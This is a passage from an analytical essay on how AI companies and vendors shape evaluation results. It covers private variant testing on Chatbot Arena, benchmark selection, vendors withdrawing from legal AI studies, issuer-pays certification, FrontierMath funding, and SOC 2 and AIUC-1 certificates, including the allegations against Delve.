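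The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy for preferred providers. The operator replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed both this and the private variants they had entered for the experiment. But the operator promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version was not fully clear.

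In its first reply, the operator stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that the reply missed the paper's most interesting point, because a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Outsiders could also have used the unpublished scores to judge how reliably the company built good models.

Private testing also gives providers a lasting benefit, the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues raised their own share of these questions from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by entering three variants instead of one. They then trained a small model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. With 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent, while its score on a general-knowledge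 test fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The operator objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. That is a fair reason for caution about the size of the effect, but the model clearly got better at answering Arena's prompts without getting better at general knowledge.

#### What has changed since

LMArena has changed its rules several times. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, stated that all providers could test several variants before release. If a provider tested more than ten in parallel, the leaderboard would mark its score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena replaced this in September with a "preliminary" mark for every model that had first run anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

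Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 also deal with the Llama 4 problem (Arena, 2026). A company that wants a score for a model it has not yet fully released must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has retested the model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* asked above all that every score stay public once earned. The leaderboard's operator did not adopt this. Companies can still test several variants and get the results privately, and the 2026 rules don't require anyone to disclose how many were tested. Readers can see from a "preliminary" mark that a score may change, but they cannot tell whether it was the best of two variants or 27.

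### Choosing the benchmark

A company with only one model can still choose which test results to publicise. Suppose five equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, and luck alone decides which one comes first on each. The chance that a given model leads at least one benchmark is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, so almost every company could truthfully announce a first place. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this chance, but companies also have hundreds of benchmarks to choose from, which raises it.

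Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that developers can also be selective within one benchmark, by highlighting the groups of tasks on which their model does well. They do not measure how often this happens. Measuring it would be hard because outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran but did not report. A company may leave out a benchmark because its model scored badly, the test was broken or there was not enough time.

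Companies can also influence which benchmarks exist, as when OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI also promoted SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) accepted that the changes fixed real problems, but suspected that, of the many ways to fix them, OpenAI had chosen the one that favoured its own models.

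Reiter only suspected this, and OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence against it. In early 2026 the company dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although the newsletter Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI's models were well behind the leader on that test. A company that chose benchmarks purely for advertising would not have recommended it.

### Changing the test set-up

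Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may run it differently. They decide which tools the model can use, how long it may think, how many attempts it gets and what to do about tasks that fail to load. Arnav (2026), in *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, describes how three AI companies ran SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Benjamin Arnav had written OpenAI's own post on the benchmark's flaws and noticed the differences while working on it. According to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, the conditions included these:

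| Model | Tasks used | Runs averaged | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Not given | Command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 5 | No planning tool; reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Apparently 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Apparently 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
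| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | 4 | Not given |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command-line, file and submission tools |

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with the software environment. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477 tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8 per cent, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4 per cent, if it solved them all. That range is small, but it is wider than the leads of a point or two that companies often celebrate in launch announcements.

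Scores averaged over different numbers of runs can still be compared. An average over 25 runs varies less than an average over 5, but both estimate the same quantity, and neither tends to be higher. Arnav therefore goes too far in calling nearly all the scores in one Anthropic table incomparable, at least as far as the number of runs is concerned. Publishing only the best of the 25 runs would inflate the score. Turning on reasoning or adding tools can also change what the model can do, so if the set-up differs between versions, part of a rise in score may come from that difference.

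Majority voting has a similar effect. The model answers each question many times, and the company counts only the most common answer. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, voting over nine attempts will raise its score to at least 73 per cent. Arnav reports that on AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used 64 attempts per question for o1 and 8 for o3, and had apparently dropped voting by GPT-5, when it added tools. Cutting the number of attempts would, if anything, have lowered the later score, so changes in method don't always favour the new model.

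Arnav does not accuse the companies of picking set-ups for their scores. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and if three of ten planned runs fail, nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them. Companies can also argue that a model works best with the tools its makers trained it on. But outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the score. Reiter recounts that when the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the results were much lower than OpenAI's. Reiter thought OpenAI's set-up could perhaps be justified. A customer using different tools would still get something closer to Cuadron's result.

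Arnav proposes that an outside body run each model twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard set, and publish both scores at launch. The company could then show its product at its best, and readers could still compare it with others. Testing would cost more, and someone would have to check that the company released the same model it submitted, which Arnav admits is hard.

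### Leaving the comparison

The last choice a vendor can make is whether to appear in the results at all. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison of legal AI tools on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting clauses. It also scored a group of lawyers on the same questions. The terms of participation let each vendor withdraw its product from any task, or from the whole study, before publication.

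Three vendors withdrew from tasks. LexisNexis withdrew from three after Vals AI had written the report, so its product does not appear anywhere in the results. Harvey withdrew from the task on EDGAR, the US database of company filings, and vLex withdrew from the task on building chronologies.

Withdrawing a score changes the average of those that remain. If k scores have an average of M and someone removes a score of x, the average rises by (M − x) / (k − 1), or falls if x was above M. For chronologies, Vals AI published four scores, with an average of 76.3 per cent:

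| Who did the task | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 80.2 |
| Harvey | 80.2 |
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 78.0 |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 66.9 |

The score of vLex's product is not public. If it had been 60, the average of all five products would have been 73.1, and the withdrawal would have raised it by about 3 points. If it had been 85, the withdrawal would have lowered the average from 78.1. Vendors have more reason to withdraw low scores than high ones, so averages across many such studies will tend to be too high.

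These averages also include the lawyers' scores, which matters more as vendors drop out. On the EDGAR task, the only remaining AI product scored 55.2 per cent and the lawyers scored 70.1, so the published "task average" was 62.7. A reader who took this for the typical score of an AI product would overestimate it by 7.5 points.

Vendors could also decline tasks from the start, which affects comparisons between them. CoCounsel averaged 79.5 per cent on the four tasks it entered, and Harvey averaged 77.5 on the six it stayed in. Harvey did better on the four tasks they shared, averaging 80.6, but its overall average included two tasks that CoCounsel had skipped. One of these was redlining (marking changes to a contract), where Harvey scored 65. CoCounsel may have had a good reason for skipping them, as Vals AI says vendors signed up for tasks where their products offered something comparable.

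Vals AI was unusually open about withdrawals, naming the vendors that withdrew and the tasks they left. But it wrote in its summary that Harvey "opted into six out of seven tasks", while a table further down shows that Harvey opted into all seven and then withdrew from one. Readers who stop at the summary will learn that Harvey got the top AI score on five of its six tasks, but not that it withdrew from the seventh.

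Readers also can't be sure why a vendor left. When LexisNexis withdrew, Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* predicted that people would see the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a damning verdict on the product's results. A vendor might also leave because it thinks the questions are unfair or is about to replace the version tested. It is still reasonable to suspect poor results when a vendor leaves after the report is written.

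A second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research and was published in October 2025. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 per cent, the lawyers scored 69 per cent, and the report stated that all of the AI products had outperformed the lawyers. The three largest legal research companies were missing. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. The report again states that vendors could withdraw but, unlike the February report, does not name any that did. If it had included one more product with a score below 69 per cent, the statement about "all" the AI products would have been false.

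Vals AI has a practical reason for these terms. It tests products only with the vendor's explicit approval, and fewer vendors would agree if they couldn't withdraw. A study with four willing vendors is more useful to a law firm than no study. But the right to withdraw doesn't have to last until publication. If vendors had to decide before seeing their scores, they could still avoid a test they thought unsuitable, though a vendor that had run its own trials might already be able to guess its results.

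Staying in an evaluation can also be good advertising. Alexi, one of the three specialist companies in the October study, told customers that taking part "particularly when some competitors opted out" signalled a commitment to transparency. Alexi was entitled to mention this, since it had taken a risk that others avoided. But without those competitors' results, customers could not tell from the study whether Alexi's product was better than theirs.

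## Who pays for certification and why weak certificates survive

Buyers could protect themselves from selective reporting by assuming the worst about every result a vendor leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that if all buyers did this, almost every vendor would volunteer the truth. In practice many buyers are more trusting, and vendors can often choose their certifier.

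### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose five vendors sell software to clinics. The products are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month, and clinics know this range but not which product is which. If nobody publishes test results, clinics will pay the average, $60. The best vendor then publishes its results to prove that its product is worth $100. The other four are worth $50 on average, so the $80 vendor publishes too. The average of the rest falls to $40, so the $60 vendor publishes, and then to $30, so the $40 vendor does the same. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and clinics can infer that its product is worth $20. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked everywhere, governments would not need to make sellers disclose anything.

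Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result. All of them are doubtful for AI products:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Quality runs along one scale | A product can be accurate for most users and biased against some |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | Some vendors have never tested their product properly |
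| Disclosure costs nothing | Testing and legal review cost money |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards rivals | Two rivals may both stay silent to avoid a price war |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Some buyers want only a product that meets the minimum |
| Buyers all want the same thing | A hospital may care about missed cases, a small clinic about false alarms |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Many assume that a silent seller is about average |
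| Buyers know the range of quality on sale | In a new market, few people know what a good score is |

Cost alone can stop the unravelling. If publishing costs each vendor the equivalent of $25 a month, the $100 and $80 vendors will still publish. The $60 vendor would keep only $35, but it can get $40 by staying silent along with the two vendors below it. Clinics then can't tell a $60 product from a $20 one. Untested products have a similar effect, because clinics can't tell a vendor that is withholding bad results from one that has no results.

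Weak certificates can also survive because buyers are not suspicious enough of what sellers leave out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Clinics that buy software once every few years get little feedback of that kind.

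Compulsory disclosure can discourage sellers from looking for flaws in their products. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that must publish every study of side effects and therefore runs fewer of them.

### Twenty-one FactSheets without results

American public agencies have created something close to a real-world test of the argument. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions, including how they measure performance and how well the product currently performs. The coalition keeps the completed forms in a searchable register. A vendor that already has good results can use the form to show them to customers with very little effort.

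Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance. Other vendors gave a figure but did not describe the test data, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None reported results on a publicly available dataset. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks for that.

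Unravelling clearly did not happen here, but this doesn't show that the silent vendors had worse products. Some may have had poor results, and others may never have measured anything. In interviews, vendors also worried about publishing sensitive information that competitors could read.

Buyers put little pressure on vendors. Coalition staff mainly check whether a form is complete and leave each agency to judge the answers. Vendors must submit a form to join the coalition, so they have a reason to fill it in even with no results to report. Several vendors treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. An agency employee said that staff there didn't want to get technical and cared only whether the product solved their problem.

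The researchers found that the forms had a more modest use as a starting point for conversation. A vendor may give an agency its figures at a later meeting, which the study would not have captured. One vendor said that sharing more had brought better opportunities with state and local governments. But a small town may not have anyone who can ask the right follow-up questions. Agencies without that expertise often rely on SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates, which cover a company's general practices and provide little information about how its AI behaves.

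### When the vendor chooses the certifier

A certificate could replace the missing results if the certifier had good reasons to be strict. But the vendor usually chooses the certifier and pays the fee, an arrangement called "issuer pays". AI developers, including OpenAI, pay for some of their outside assessments this way.

Suppose 100 vendors want a certificate that costs $20,000 a year, and 60 of them deserve it. A strict certifier passes those 60 and earns $1.2 million a year. A lenient one passes all 100 and earns $2 million. If buyers can't tell the two certificates apart, the 40 weak vendors will go to the lenient certifier. The 60 good vendors may follow, because a certifier that tests less can also charge less. If they do, buyers learn nothing from its certificate, because 60 per cent of certified vendors are good, the same share as among all 100.

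Vendors can also shop around among honest certifiers. If each of three certifiers has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing a product that should fail, a vendor that tries all three has a 49 per cent chance of at least one pass. Buyers see only the pass. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work by Skreta and Veldkamp showing that published credit ratings can be too high for this reason even if every agency's ratings are right on average.

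The best-known case is the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues describe how banks that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky loans, and investors relied on those ratings. Defenders of the agencies said the agencies were reluctant to downgrade bonds because of a long-standing policy of smoothing ratings over the business cycle. That policy may explain why some downgrades came late, but it doesn't explain why the first ratings were so high.

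Some buyers have little interest in a strict certifier either. A purchasing manager whose employer requires a security report needs a document for the file. If the product later fails, the manager can show that the company followed its procedure, and a lenient report serves this purpose as well as a strict one. (The allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, concern this kind of market.) If enough buyers think this way, a vendor that pays for a stricter examination gets nothing extra for its money.

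### A trust seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, two organisations that certified privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. The study used safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for roughly half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a separate email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

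| Websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

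Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to get a certificate. TRUSTe made it easy for them to get one by relying largely on sites' own statements. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. The New York Attorney General later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

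In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. According to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006), TRUSTe also said that Edelman's method was faulty and that many of the worst sites had already left its list. TRUSTe's figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still end up with a worse group than average if the sites that apply start out worse.

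A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, and TRUSTe's privacy seal did not promise protection from either. Edelman replied that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. That seems likely, but it makes the study better evidence against the impression the seal gave than against TRUSTe's stated rules. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

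BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the study were untrustworthy, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 per cent, and the study doesn't show that the seal was better than no seal. But the difference between BBBOnLine's share and TRUSTe's is too large to be explained by chance. Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so the fee alone can't explain why TRUSTe's seal was so much worse.

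BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, struggled. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that a weak seal can survive for years if users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from the trust those companies had earned. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites TRUSTe certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy. By January 2006, the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's full list had risen to 3.4 per cent. The figure in the table is higher because it covers only popular sites. The trend is based on the assumption that sites had not changed their behaviour since they joined.

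A website can also measure a seal's effect on sales by showing it to only half its visitors. If the seal raises sales, renewing the certificate makes sense whether or not the seal means anything.

### Changing who hires the auditor

Edelman's study compares two certifiers that differed in many ways, so it can't show what would happen if sellers no longer chose their certifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this directly in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there requires highly polluting factories to choose and pay an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they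 reported.

The experiment included 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
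- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that only 41 per cent met it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of factories as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' readings showed. The new system cut this gap by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points.

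Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution from factories in the reformed group fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders, so factories slightly over the limit had less reason to act.

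This is much stronger evidence than the study of web seals because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random. But they introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. If the factory still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency may bring the auditor more work, even if the auditor expects occasional checks.

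AI evaluations would be harder to check this way than chimney emissions, for which two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Laboratories that test a chatbot for bias may disagree because they define bias differently, and a fund that paid evaluators for agreement might encourage them to copy each other's methods. Repeat checks would work best for narrow claims, such as how many of 200 urgent messages a product flags.

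### Reputation and liability

Many economists would object that certifiers already have good reasons to be honest, because their business depends on a reputation that a scandal can destroy. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after it failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

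The lenient certifier in the earlier example earns an extra $800,000 a year from the 40 vendors that should fail. If exposure would cost it $5 million, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 16 per cent a year. Reputation therefore deters leniency best where failures are visible and people can trace them to the certificate. A boiler explosion a month after an inspection is easy to trace, but when a hiring tool turns away good applicants, the applicants and the employer may never find out. Arthur Andersen did suffer for its failure, but only after investors had lost their money.

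Dranove and Jin also describe cases where reputation makes certifiers worse. Garages that test car exhausts can attract customers by being known for easy passes. In models of rating agencies, reputation keeps the agencies honest only when a large part of their income comes from simple products, and ratings become more generous as more buyers take them at face value.

Making certifiers pay for their mistakes could make up for this. Edelman found that TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates and that BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. He proposed holding certifiers liable when they are negligent, though earlier attempts to sue auditors and rating agencies had mixed results. A certifier can also take on the risk by insuring what it certifies. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure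 steam boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the TÜV inspection bodies to this association. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, also has an insurance business. Insurance works well when losses are frequent, separate and easy to count, but a fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers at once.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that payment by sellers can make a market more transparent. If a clinic pays for a private test, only that clinic learns the result. If vendors can buy public certificates, every buyer can learn from which vendors have one and which don't. They conclude that certifiers would choose sellers as their customers anyway, so regulators need not step in. This is a good reason not to ban payment by sellers, but it depends on buyers noticing when a certificate is missing and on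 the certificates being accurate. Neither was true of TRUSTe's seal.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can also pay for the test that others will use to judge it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Epoch AI did not mention the funding when it published the benchmark in November 2024. It first acknowledged it on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 and advertised a score of about 25 per cent on the test. Earlier models had scored no more than about 2 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

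The following month Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check scores independently. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu admitted that it had made a mistake in not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said the organisation could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

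There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The released version of o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's announced results were for a different version with more computing power, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher than 10 per cent.

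Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have gained an advantage by using them to pick the best of several versions of its model, as companies can with private variants on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened. A written agreement and a finished set of secret problems would have resolved most doubts before the launch, and neither would have cost much.

The episode also offers some support for the argument from reputation. Epoch AI's expert audience objected within weeks, and Epoch AI responded with an apology and more detail. But most certifiers that sell to ordinary businesses have no such audience, and by the time Epoch AI responded, OpenAI had already benefited from the score on launch day.

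### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, for instance 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. On 2025 figures, that would have been $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

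A voluntary fund would be quick to set up because it needs no new law. But a company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing, and the people running the fund would have to consider that whenever they made an unpopular choice. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want legislation to make payment compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work through an independent committee. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it could not choose its own. Evaluators would receive the same pay whatever they found. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator could block.

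| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Most outside evaluations of AI | The developer | The developer |
| Audits of US public companies | The company | The company |
| "Skilled person" reviews of UK financial firms | The firm | The regulator or the firm |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | AI companies, voluntarily | The fund |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI companies, by law | A committee under the fund's administrator |
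| Gujarat experiment | A pool raised for the study | The researchers, at random |

Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model because companies must by law fund it. But that money pays for supervising auditors, and companies still hire the auditors themselves. The British reviews are a closer precedent for separating payment from selection, because the regulator can appoint the reviewer and bill the firm. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, and their own experiment lasted only two years. There is therefore little experience of how a permanent fund would work.

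A fund would also create a new concentration of power. If one administrator assigns all the work, evaluators will want to please it, and a mistake in its rules will affect every evaluation. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that charitable money already causes a similar problem, because the same donors often support both evaluators and groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. Leicht would keep the two separate. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they too have an interest in a fund that companies would have to pay into.

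The results from Gujarat suggest that any fund should spend part of its money on repeating evaluations. If a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range, a $10 million contribution would pay for eight audits and for a different team to redo about one in five of them from scratch. Spending it all on first audits would pay for ten, but the fund would be much less likely to find out which of them were wrong.

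For smaller vendors, the members of the GovAI Coalition could agree on one laboratory for each type of product and accept results only from that laboratory, which wouldn't require a national fund. The vendor would still pay for the testing, at a fixed fee, but could no longer shop around for a laboratory likely to pass its product.

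## SOC 2 and AIUC-1: two certificates used to sell AI products

Few buyers can arrange a common laboratory, so most accept the documents that vendors already have. Vendors selling software to American businesses usually provide a SOC 2 report, which covers how they protect customers' data. Since 2025, some sellers of AI agents have also displayed AIUC-1, a certificate for the agents themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI work, is a useful comparison because separate bodies write its criteria, carry out the audits and supervise the auditors.

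| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | A company's controls over customer data | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | A company's system for managing AI |
| Who writes the criteria | The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body | AIUC, a start-up, with outside contributors | Committees of ISO and the IEC |
| Who tests | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC attacks the agent; an auditor reviews the evidence | A certification body |
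| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who oversees the auditor | State boards of accountancy, and other accountants through peer review | AIUC | An accreditation body |
| What the buyer sees | Often a badge; the full report on request | A badge; the full report if the vendor shares it | A certificate |

### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. In a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. An independent accountant then lists the vendor's controls, such as cutting off departing employees' access to customer data. The accountant also explains how each control was tested, reports the result, and gives an overall opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

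Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, objects to the phrase in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) because it suggests that every certified vendor has met the same requirements. An examination can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and correctly). A vendor also receives a SOC 2 report even if the accountant's opinion is unfavourable.

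Pawlicki has a professional reason to insist on the distinction, since state law reserves these examinations for licensed accountants. But the distinction also matters to buyers, because a badge doesn't show which subjects the accountant examined or what the opinion was.

Sorrel's maker could get a spotless report on who can read patients' messages, and Sorrel would still miss 16 urgent messages out of 200.

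### Selling speed

Dozens of technology companies now sell software that gathers evidence for SOC 2 examinations. Good software saves work because an accountant can draw records directly from a client's systems instead of relying on dozens of screenshots. Most of these companies are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and refer customers to them.

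On 1 February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that some software companies were promising "compliance", a term that SOC 2 examinations never use, within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of the cheap firms it competes with: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." The software companies replied that they made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

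These networks worsen the usual conflict of interest between certifier and paying client. A single vendor hires an accounting firm about once a year, but a software company can send the same firm hundreds of customers, so the firm has far more to lose by being strict. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) told accountants to be wary of any arrangement that limits their ability to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

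### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, was one of the fastest-growing of these software companies. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and told customers that its AI could make them compliant in days. In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred customers, saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to draft audit reports publicly accessible and was writing the reports itself. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, chief executive Karun Kaushik confirmed the leak but told customers there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report".

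An anonymous author, Deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, published a much longer accusation in March, together with the leaked files. The author claimed to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with others. The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Delve left a spreadsheet with links to draft reports open to the public | The spreadsheet | Fact: Delve's chief executive confirmed it |
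| Outsiders could also open the drafts through those links | Copies of the drafts | Deepdelver's account; Delve's chief executive said the exposure was limited to the spreadsheet |
| Almost all the drafts share some of the same wording | Text searches of 494 SOC 2 drafts | Anyone with the files can repeat the count |
| Drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before customers had described their systems | Drafts with the customer's sections still blank | Deepdelver's reading of the files; Delve has called the drafts a starting point |
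| Auditors signed without examining the evidence | Matching drafts and final reports | Allegation |
| Delve supplied false evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The author's account and screenshots | Allegation |

The most widely repeated figure is that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) went further and wrote that only the company name, logo and signature changed. What Deepdelver counted was narrower. One clumsy sentence about security software appeared in 493 files, and a similar search for an ungrammatical phrase found 492. The figure is a count of files that share a sentence, and it doesn't measure how alike the files are overall. (Captain Compliance's article also advertises a discount on the software of another compliance company.)

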